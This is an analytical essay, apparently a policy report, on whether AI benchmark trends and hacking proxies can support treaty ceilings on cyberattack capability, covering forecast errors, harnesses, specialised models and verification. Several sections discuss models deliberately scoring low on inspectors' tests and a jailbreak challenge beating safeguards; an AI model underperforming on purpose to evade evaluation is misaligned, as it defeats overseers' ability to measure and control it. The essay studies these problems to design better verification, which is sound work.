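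A general index can also stay near its trend while one of the skills it covers moves far ahead. Suppose that an index is a simple average of ten fields, each of which normally gains 14.5 points a year. If nine fields gain 14.5 points and hacking gains 29.5, the average gain is

$$\frac{9 \times 14.5 + 29.5}{10} = 16.$$

Suppose an index is the simple average of scores in ten fields, each of which normally gains 15 points a year. If hacking makes two years of progress in one year and the other nine fields stay on trend, the index ends up only 1.5 points above trend, which is close to the actual gap between GPT-6 Astra and Epoch's trend line. Nobody could tell from the index alone whether all ten fields were slightly ahead or one was far ahead. Epoch's index weights its benchmarks in a more complicated way, but any average has this problem.

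Even when no field is ahead, steady growth on the index can mean a large change on a particular test. Under Epoch's formula, a 17-point gain, like that from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, would raise a score of 5% to 17% on a benchmark with a slope as gentle as WeirdML's, or to 65% on one as steep as ARC-AGI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly finds that every five points on the index have meant roughly one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At that rate, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean an eightfold increase in task length each year.

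Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than they would have even with a steep slope. The test puts a model into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve almost all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September. If scores had risen with the index as steeply as they did on the original ARC-AGI, the index's trend over those months would have taken the best score from 0.5% to about 2%.

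A different test set-up raised the score again. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard version removes the model's own reasoning after each move, so that models from different companies can be compared fairly. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep that reasoning. Even a perfect forecast of the standard score would have underestimated what the model could do by 37 points.

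The games are harmless, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' caution that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. The games still matter for inferring ceilings because a score near zero in March gave no indication that most would be solved by September, as with the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench.

### Models that the public has not seen

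The index also stays close to its trend partly because most of its scores come from released models. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the company's internal version of the index, which included models still under development and showed progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, the internal models' results show that the change was more than a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, which someone looking only at public models could still dispute.

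The figure of 1.9 warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

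METR and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same evidence about whether a threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two organisations were on good terms and shared extensive data, whereas rival states would have less data and more reason to disagree.

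### The case that the trends exaggerate

Naam thinks the main error is the opposite one, that benchmark-based estimates of task length are too high. He compares them with data on AI performance in real work at Google and OpenAI. By his estimate, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and he finds the gap is growing.

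One likely reason is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, and few of them punish mistakes. METR tried to cover some of what was missing in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

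The trends may well exaggerate how soon a model could black out a city, but be fairly accurate about its progress at finding and exploiting flaws. Much of hacking resembles programming, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error. But a real power grid has defenders, and a mistake may alert them. OpenAI also blamed GPT-5.5's failure to produce a working exploit on poor judgement about which leads to follow.

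Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. That is a good objection if the question is whether a company could replace its engineers, but reliability matters less to attackers who can keep trying. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show how much the choice of bar matters. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. At an 80% standard, the agents fail at these tasks in both months. But with three independent attempts, a 35% success rate gives a 73% chance of at least one success, up from 34% at the March rate.

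If trends do overestimate capabilities, a ceiling based on them is safe but stricter than necessary. The host state would have to stop or restrict models that could not have carried out the attack, and it would have good grounds for asking to raise the limit.

### Why the average error is the wrong measure

Forecasters usually judge a method by its average error, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. If one forecaster's predictions of scores on a simulated attack are always 8 points too high and another's are always 8 points too low, both have an average error of 8 points. But if an inspector used their forecasts as ceilings, every model would exceed the second forecaster's ceiling and none would exceed the first's.

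A forecasting method's average error can also be larger than the success rate that a rule allows. Suppose a treaty allows a success rate of at most 5% and the forecast for the next model is 2%. The best route in the test by Pimpale and colleagues had a typical error of 8.2 points. An error of that size would mean that the model scored about 10%, twice the limit, because a score cannot fall below zero. Errors are probably smaller near zero than in the middle of the scale, but an average over all scores does not show how much smaller.

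For a ceiling, the inspector should count how often models exceeded it. If $u_i$ is the ceiling that the method would have set for model $i$, and $y_i$ is the score the model then reached, two numbers are useful:

$$\text{breach rate} = \frac{\text{number of models with } y_i > u_i}{n}, \qquad \text{average excess} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, y_i - u_i).$$

The breach rate measures how often models exceeded their ceilings, and the average excess measures by how much. A model far below its ceiling adds nothing to either, so a method could do well on both by setting every ceiling at 100%. The inspector would therefore also have to report how many harmless models the ceilings would have stopped.

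Few forecasting methods have a long enough record to show that their ceilings are rarely broken. Even if all 38 models in the test by Pimpale and colleagues had stayed below their ceilings, the true breach rate could still be as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence. Only some of the 38 set records, and record-setting models are the most likely to break a ceiling.

A limit based on a trend also needs a margin for error in the doubling time. If the forecaster assumes a doubling time of $D_{\text{assumed}}$ months, the true one is $D_{\text{true}}$, and evaluators update the forecast every $T$ months, then the forecast falls behind by

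$$T\left(\frac{1}{D_{\text{true}}} - \frac{1}{D_{\text{assumed}}}\right) \text{ doublings}.$$

If evaluators used AISI's slower figure and the faster one were correct, their forecast would be about one doubling too low after a year. If they measured the best models again every three months and restarted the forecast from there, the error would be about 20%. Neither error estimate accounts for a single model far above the forecast, like the two that exceeded both of AISI's trends.

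## Whether an inference drawn from other models holds for a rival's model

Researchers fitted almost all of these curves and trends to models whose developers wanted high scores and mostly trained them for general use. A state preparing to attack a rival's power grid might instead train a model mainly for hacking, run it with private software and want it to do badly on the inspector's tests. The method of Ruan and colleagues relies on a new model resembling the models used in the fit, and each of these choices makes that resemblance less likely.

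### Training for one field

Commercial developers already specialise a little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single number for each model to predict its scores, and does so accurately for most benchmarks with plenty of data. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

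A model trained for a single field can depart much further from the pattern. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters almost entirely on mathematics. In *Limite 1B*, they report that it scored 94% on AIME 2026, a contest for strong secondary-school students in the United States. They estimate that training took $1.71 \times 10^{21}$ operations, between a tenth and a thousandth of the compute used to train other models with similar scores. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone train such a model without approval, because the treaty's lower threshold is $10^{22}$ operations.

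The estimate may leave out part of the real cost. Prignano and colleagues used distillation, in which a model learns from answers that another model has produced. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the main training run alone would account for

$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^9) \times (2.37 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. That leaves little room for the compute behind the answers. But a rival could save compute in the same way, by learning from larger models that already exist.

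An earlier example shows how far off a prediction from general scores could be. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) compares VibeThinker-1.5B, a small model specialised in reasoning, with DeepSeek R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 46.7% and R1 scored 71.5%. An inspector who expected the same gap in log-odds on AIME 2025, where R1 scored 70.0%, would have predicted 45% for the small model, which actually scored 74.4%.

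Specialised models also do well on some cybersecurity tests. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that beat one 15 times its size at classifying software vulnerabilities. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a model with 20 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1 at linking vulnerabilities and bug reports to their underlying weaknesses. These tasks are closer to defence than to attack, so the results are only weak evidence about models specialised for attack.

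The best evidence on attack skills suggests a smaller gain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology performance rose to about the level of o3, a stronger general model, partly because it stopped refusing questions. It hardly improved at hacking, and without hints it still failed every simulated network attack.

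Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's hacking failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. If general weaknesses like these hold a model back, training on hacking alone won't help much, and its general scores remain a useful guide to its hacking ability. But later models have fewer such weaknesses, so the same training might now achieve more. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on a fairly small set of tasks, none of which involved a previously unknown flaw in real software.

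They found a second reason to trust general scores. OpenAI had cut several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general scores and no such cut. So a moderate change in training data doesn't necessarily move a model off the curve. Limite's training data departed much further from the usual mix.

### The software around the model

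In 2024, Meta published a set of hacking tests on which every language model did poorly. Models received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without first writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought that no human expert would work this way. Their system, Project Naptime, let models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked each answer automatically, so a model could make several separate attempts.

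The Naptime software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests from 5% to 71%. The table shows results for all four models that Glazunov and Brand tested, with their own rerun of Meta's test as the baseline.

| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 14% |
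| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 40% | 96% |

An inspector who had used only Meta's prompt would have found four almost equally weak models. No fixed correction for better software would have worked, because one model gained 69 percentage points and another gained only one. The gain also depended on the task. On a different set of memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score rose only from 32% to 36%.

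Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use complex tools. If so, an inspector relying on experience with weaker models would expect too little from better software. Small changes can matter too. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score with 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

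The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, still greatly affected scores in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning and summarised long histories. With the second harness, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. The 99.9% run cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7% run.

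OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and summarising history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. An inspector might have tried to correct Astra's standard score by applying that gain, but the same increase in log-odds would have raised it from 62.7% to only 87%.

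ARC Prize now publishes scores from a standard harness and scores from runs that use the features a developer built for its model. An inspector estimating a ceiling needs the higher score, which comes from the runs with the developer's features. But rivals negotiating a treaty would naturally favour the standard harness, because it is neutral between developers.

A neutral harness can also miss the most dangerous ability altogether. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. With the common harness, only Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest level, at which an attacker can run any code in the engine. One other model reached that level on two of the flaws, but only with private software. The gap had closed by September. Willison, a software developer,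 notes on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this benchmark.

### More computation at run time

A state can also get more from an existing model by letting it work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon in hacking of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A twentyfold increase in tokens makes the time horizon about seven times as long. If another twentyfold increase had the same effect, a billion tokens would give about 98 hours, although AISI's estimates do not extend that far.

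The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Its estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget. An inspector who used that budget could underestimate both the current model's capabilities and the rate of improvement.

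A small token budget can reduce a model's score to zero. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Most failures below that budget are not evidence of whether the model had the necessary skills.

The inspector can reduce this problem by raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI found that every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. In hacking, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size needs twice as large an increase in budget as the last. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) add in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a score can level off because of the test's own limits on time or turns. They tested up to 12 models with deliberately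 simple methods and describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve.

Some attackers, but not all, can also use computation to make repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They think a well-funded attacker could afford this when searching a copy of the software for flaws. On a live system, so many attempts would probably attract attention. A ceiling for an attack on a power grid might therefore allow for thousands of attempts at finding a flaw but only a few at using it.

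### When the score decides compliance

Developers today usually help evaluators by trying to raise their models' scores. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so it investigated and published the settings that improved the result. If a treaty had limited that score, OpenAI's government would have had a reason to keep the settings secret, and an inspector might have continued to accept the 7.8% score.

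A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Here, a rival's model may score below its real ability. If the inspector's margin for error is based on models whose developers wanted high scores, it does not cover that possibility. Adding more such models would not help, because they show only how large prediction errors are when nobody is trying to cause them.

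The host state could also influence the score by negotiating the rules. In ExploitGym, another benchmark described by Cheng and colleagues, models try to break into software through a particular flaw. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17%) through the intended flaw, and on 226 (25%) if any flaw counted. Researchers have good reasons to separate the two, but an attacker could use any flaw. A host state would prefer to count only the intended flaw, because that gives a lower score.

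Incentives already affect which scores people hear about. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same comparison. The comparison exaggerated progress, whereas a state defending its compliance would want to quote the lower score.

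### What a rival gives up

Specialising a model and hiding it both have drawbacks. Prignano and colleagues say that Limite may misinterpret a request outside mathematics, or replace it with a mathematical problem that looks similar. A state that trained a model this narrowly for hacking could not also use it to run its ministries or sell it to companies. The state would need a separate programme, and any of that programme's staff might talk to an inspector.

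However, narrow models can be cheap, and they can be used with other models. Prignano and colleagues suggest that a general model could send mathematical questions to many copies of Limite and combine the answers. A state could similarly pair a general model with one that specialises in hacking. Each might pass the inspector's tests separately even if the two together could carry out an attack that neither could alone, so the inspector would have to test the combination.

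Specialising may also be getting easier. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7% on GPQA Diamond in November 2025. Its successor, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), has twice as many parameters and scored 70.2% seven months later. It still trailed the strongest large models on that benchmark, although its mathematics scores were among the best.

A varied set of proxy tasks makes both specialisation and hiding easier to detect. Training in one field often improves performance in related ones, so an inspector who tests those fields may notice the training. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that a model whose reinforcement learning used only mathematics and physics scored 69.4% on olympiad-style chemistry problems, which the paper attributes to skills carrying over. The model scored only 25.0% on biology problems, so the tests have to cover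 fields close to the one trained.

Scores on most benchmarks still rise and fall together, as Ruan and colleagues found. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores among leading models. This correlation makes an unusual pattern easier to notice, but it also means a dozen tests provide far fewer than a dozen independent checks.

A made-up example shows how much extra tests help. The inspector uses a model's general scores to predict that it will succeed half the time on each of several hacking tasks. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of $s = 1$ log-odds unit on each task, and the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average over $n$ tasks is then

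$$s_{\text{average}} = s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

The inspector investigates any model whose average is so low that an honest model would fall below it only 5% of the time.

| Hacking tasks | Correlation between errors | Investigate below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 16% |
| 16 | 0 | 40% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 23% |

An inspector would detect a modest shortfall with sixteen tasks whose errors are unrelated. If the errors are correlated, the sixteen tasks help much less, and adding more of the same kind barely helps. The tasks should therefore differ in the skills they require, the software they use and the people who wrote them.

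### Which information repairs the inference

The inspector could ask the host for more than test scores. Training compute and loss would show how much computation the training used and how well the model predicts text. The training data and weights would reveal more, but a state would least want to share them with a rival. The table shows how much each kind of information would help.

| Problem | Scores alone | Adding training compute and loss | Adding training data and weights |
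|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised training | Help if the tests cover the field or its close neighbours | Help a little, if loss is measured on text from the field | Help a lot |
| Better software or more computation at run time | Help if the inspector can raise the budget and choose the software | Add almost nothing | Help, but do not reveal the host's private software |
| A reason to score low | Help only if the scores do not fit together | Help to show that a score is suspiciously low | Help a lot, if the weights are those the host really uses |

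Total compute is a poor guide to specialisation, as Limite's small training run shows. Loss is more useful if the inspector measures it on technical text about hacking, but it can miss what a model learns after the main training run. Before its later training, Limite scored 3.3% on AIME 2026 with a plain prompt. The final model scored 94%, so an inspector who examined only the earlier checkpoint would have had little idea how capable the final model would be. The later training data would have shown the developers' aim directly.

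Training compute matters more when the host has a reason to want low scores, because inspectors can use it to predict a model's capabilities without relying on the model's answers. If a model was trained with as much compute as the strongest known models but scored like a much weaker one, the inspector would have grounds to look further. The host might reply, sometimes correctly, that its engineers used the compute less efficiently.

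The host could also understate its compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, and that inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check it. The host would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Inspectors would need to rerun the work in a data centre that both states trust not to leak secrets, which would be hard to arrange, according to the paper.

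An inspector who had the weights could test the model with better software and further training instead of relying on the performance the host shows. The inspector would first have to confirm that the weights belong to the model the host uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this inside protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. It warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

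All of this information is about models the host has declared. Prignano and colleagues used 48 H100 chips for Limite's main training run, less than half of what would fit in a shipping container. To find an undeclared specialist model trained on so few chips, inspectors would probably have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as likely to be effective for many kinds of claim.

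## What a treaty ceiling resting on such inferences would need

A treaty could use the inspector's hacking puzzles as a trigger, so that a score above an agreed level entitles inspectors to examine the model more closely. It could also use them as a ceiling, so that a score below that level certifies that the model complies. The puzzles and the agreed level could be the same in both cases, but an error would have different consequences.

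In the earlier made-up example, 20 of 100 models could attack a power grid, the puzzles miss 10% of those 20, and they wrongly flag 30% of the harmless models. If the puzzles are used as a trigger, inspectors look more closely at 42 models, 18 of which are dangerous. Inspectors who picked 42 models at random would expect to find about eight dangerous ones. The puzzles miss two dangerous models, but these have not been certified, and a whistleblower or a later test could still lead inspectors to them. If the puzzles are used as a ceiling, the 58 models they don't flag are certified, including the two dangerous ones. The inspecting state would then rely on those certificates, perhaps by holding back its own models or spending less on defending its grid.

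Let $L$ be the damage from certifying a dangerous model, $c$ the cost of stopping a harmless one, and $p$ the chance that a model with a low score is dangerous. Certifying the model makes sense only if

$$pL < (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If an attack would do 100 times as much damage as stopping a harmless model, $p$ has to be below 1%. The puzzles leave it at 3.4%, so they fail as a ceiling, even though using them as a trigger doubled the inspectors' success. If the attack would do only 20 times as much damage, the cutoff is 4.8% and the puzzles are good enough. The two states are unlikely to agree on this ratio, because the host bears the loss when harmless models are stopped and the other state suffers the attack.

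Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A test designed to convince sceptics of a danger should raise few false alarms, but it may miss many real dangers. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so its negative result would be a poor basis for a certificate. A ceiling puts the burden of proof on developers, as Miotti and Wasil want, so it needs a test that rarely misses a real danger.

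### What 22 models can prove

The states could estimate the miss rate by back-testing. They would take earlier models that can complete the most realistic simulation of the attack, give them the puzzles, and count how many stay below the alarm level. If $n$ such models produce no miss, the 95% upper limit $m$ on the miss rate solves

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05.$$

With 22 models, as in Apollo Research's back-test, the limit is about 13%, provided that all of them could do the target task and their results are independent. Models from one family share training data and methods, so a test that misses one will probably miss the others. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. The table applies this correction to 22 models from five families.

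| Assumption about the 22 models | Effective number | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All capable and independent | 22 | 13% |
| Only half capable, but independent | 11 | 24% |
| All capable, correlation of 0.5 within families | 8 | 31% |
| All capable, families always miss together | 5 | 45% |

Running the puzzles more often on each model measures the same 22 models more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a 23rd model, perhaps with a different design, would stay below the alarm level. With 100 runs each, the states would have 2,200 results, and someone who treated them all as independent would wrongly put the upper limit at 0.14%.

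To keep $p$ below 1% in the grid example, the states need a miss rate below about 2.8%. To show this at 95% confidence, they would have to test 106 capable, independent models without a single miss. A much higher miss rate is acceptable if the inference only triggers inspections. Even with a miss rate of 45%, 11 of the 35 models sent for inspection would be dangerous, a higher share than in a random selection.

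### How long a margin lasts

A safety margin gives the states time, but how much depends on the pace of progress. In an invented case, negotiators believe that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours could attack the grid, so they set the limit at a quarter of that, 10 hours. If the time horizon doubles every $D$ months, the time between reaching the limit and reaching the dangerous level is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{H_{\text{danger}}}{H_{\text{limit}}} = 2D.$$

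The table shows the result for three of the reported doubling times and how much of the fourfold margin remains after three months without a test.

| Doubling time | Time until the dangerous level | Margin left after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 3.0 times |
| 4 months | 8 months | 2.4 times |
| 89 days | About 6 months | 2.0 times |

Negotiators who relied on the seven-month figure when the 89-day one was correct would expect more than twice as much time as they had.

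These times also assume that the inspector measured the time horizon exactly and got the best out of the model. AISI found that a twentyfold increase in tokens made time horizons in hacking about seven times as long, which is more than the whole margin. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 5.5 times its central estimate. To allow for both, and for three months of progress at the fastest rate, the margin would have to be

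$$2 \times 7 \times 5.5 = 77 \text{ times}.$$

The limit would then be 31 minutes instead of 10 hours. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in February 2025, so such a limit would have stopped the best models of early 2025. If inspectors tested with the larger token budget from the start, they could drop the factor of seven, and the limit would rise to about 3.6 hours, roughly METR's estimate for GPT-5. The figures come from different tasks and success rates, and the largest errors may not occur together, so a margin of 77 is cautious. But if a treaty tied the margin to the quality of the test, the host state would have a reason to help with elicitation, because a better test would loosen its limit.

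### Terms for a clause

Each certificate would need an expiry date, calculated from the fastest doubling time that the evidence supports. With a fourfold margin and a doubling time of 89 days, a six-month certificate would leave no margin for error, while a three-month one would leave a factor of two. The certificate should expire even if nobody has retrained the model, because people may have found better software for it.

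The clause should also require a new test whenever the host has used a set amount of additional training compute. Otherwise a host could start a large training run the day after an inspection and use the resulting model for three months before anyone tested it. Testing by compute alone would miss gains from better software and algorithms, so the clause should set both a time limit and a compute limit, with a test due when either is reached. Training after the main run needs its own, lower compute limit, because it can transform a model, as it did the small mathematics model Limite.

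Using several proxies can lower the miss rate if an alarm from any one of them is enough to withhold the certificate. Suppose two tests each miss 13% of dangerous models and give false alarms for 30% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both tests would miss fewer than 2% of dangerous models, but at least one would flag 51% of harmless models. The states could not assume that the misses were independent, however. Even if the tests never both missed the same model in a sample of 22 capable models, the upper limit on the joint miss rate would still be about 13%. An extra proxy therefore helps mainly if it could fail for a different reason from the others, as a long simulated attack and a set of short puzzles might.

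For each set of proxies, the clause should state the highest miss rate consistent with the back-test, the number of capable models that rate is based on, and the families those models came from. The states should fix the alarm level before they see the scores. They could begin with open-weight models, which both can download and test without revealing anything about their own. But those models may be weaker than a rival's best, and a miss rate measured on a simulation may understate the rate on a real grid.

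The states would have to replace a benchmark once its scores no longer tracked what models can do. If nearly every model sets off the alarm, the host will press for a higher threshold. If faulty questions hold scores down, models may stay below the threshold while their abilities continue to grow. The treaty could require a new test when the best available models pass, say, 80% of the old one. It should also settle in advance what happens if the states cannot agree on a replacement, since the host would gain by delaying if old certificates stayed valid, and the other state would gain if they lapsed and all work had to stop.

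A compute limit could resolve that deadlock because it could apply whenever no valid test exists. It would also be a useful second barrier alongside the tests, since a model that deliberately scores low doesn't use fewer chips, and deception that defeats the tests would not by itself defeat the limit. Better algorithms erode the limit and may also steepen the capability trend, so both barriers could weaken together. The limit also misses small specialist models. Scher and colleagues would partly address this by prohibiting more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Limite's main training run used 48, so it would have had to take place in a monitored facility, even though its total compute would not have required approval.

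### How published proposals treat capability tests

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification that states could use to check that a reported score is genuine. The layers are security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would use them to confirm that the host state trained its models as it claims, that the test results belong to those models, and that it has no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues expect the layers based on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until they are much better developed.

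With such a system, an inspector could confirm that a model scored below an agreed level on a risk test. Baker and colleagues say it would take a separate analysis to show whether such a score addresses the danger, and they leave that to other work. That analysis would have to supply the miss rates, the margin and the choice of proxies. In one of their examples, developers must test future models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results suggest an unmanageable risk, the developers must reduce it, and confirm the reduction with further tests, before large-scale deployment. The test acts as a trigger because a bad result starts further work, and as a ceiling because a good result allows deployment. Their system covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it would leave out a model like Limite.

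*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even if states could securely test the right model, evaluation science may be too immature to establish many of the model's important properties.

Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers who exceed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Someone would still have to define unacceptable risk, and a host state could dispute it in every case.

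If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a clause on capabilities would need more frequent reviews than the annual ones some researchers suggest for compute thresholds. The campaign group PauseAI, whose proposal is among those Scholefield and colleagues review, includes a model's expected capabilities in its threshold, with GPT-4 as the benchmark. PauseAI notes that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of the threshold may be hard to enforce.

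*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses how an agreement should end, assuming that it limits training compute. Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years, with a possible two-year extension. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far.

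Finke's recommended terms include an expiry date for the agreement and assume a compute limit, but they don't include a testing schedule, proxies or miss rates. Each certificate would still need its own expiry date. At a doubling time of four months, time horizons would double 15 times in five years, and once during the notice period. A state that withdrew with a model at a quarter of the dangerous level, measured by time horizon, could therefore have one at half that level by the time the agreement stopped binding it.

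Finke considers limits on capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Finke suggests that such limits might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would describe the danger itself instead of using compute as a proxy. But Finke sees no specification of capability levels that would hold up against an adversary, and expects states to disagree about which valuable capabilities to leave unrestricted. Even if a treaty named the dangerous capability directly, an inspector who can't test an attack on a live grid would still have to use a proxy to enforce the limit.

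An example from Finke's paper suggests how much a test with a fixed budget can miss. Sharma and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, offered people rewards for making a model produce harmful output in ten test cases. In 3,000 combined hours, nobody succeeded in all ten. When Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat it within five days. The test concerned a model's safeguards rather than its abilities, but an inspector with a fixed number of hours would have the same problem.

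Earlier arms treaties also limited weapons that nobody had yet built. Finke compares the AI case to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the displacement of warships and the diameter of their guns. Inspectors can measure a gun barrel without inferring its size from smaller guns. Several parties still broke the treaty, some only in spirit and some outright.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

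In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments describe the purpose as an exchange of views on the technology's risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on model capabilities.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account. Bessent's remark is the closest the talks have come to capability tests. Sharing methods would be a sensible start on choosing proxies, but it would not commit either state to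 a score. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

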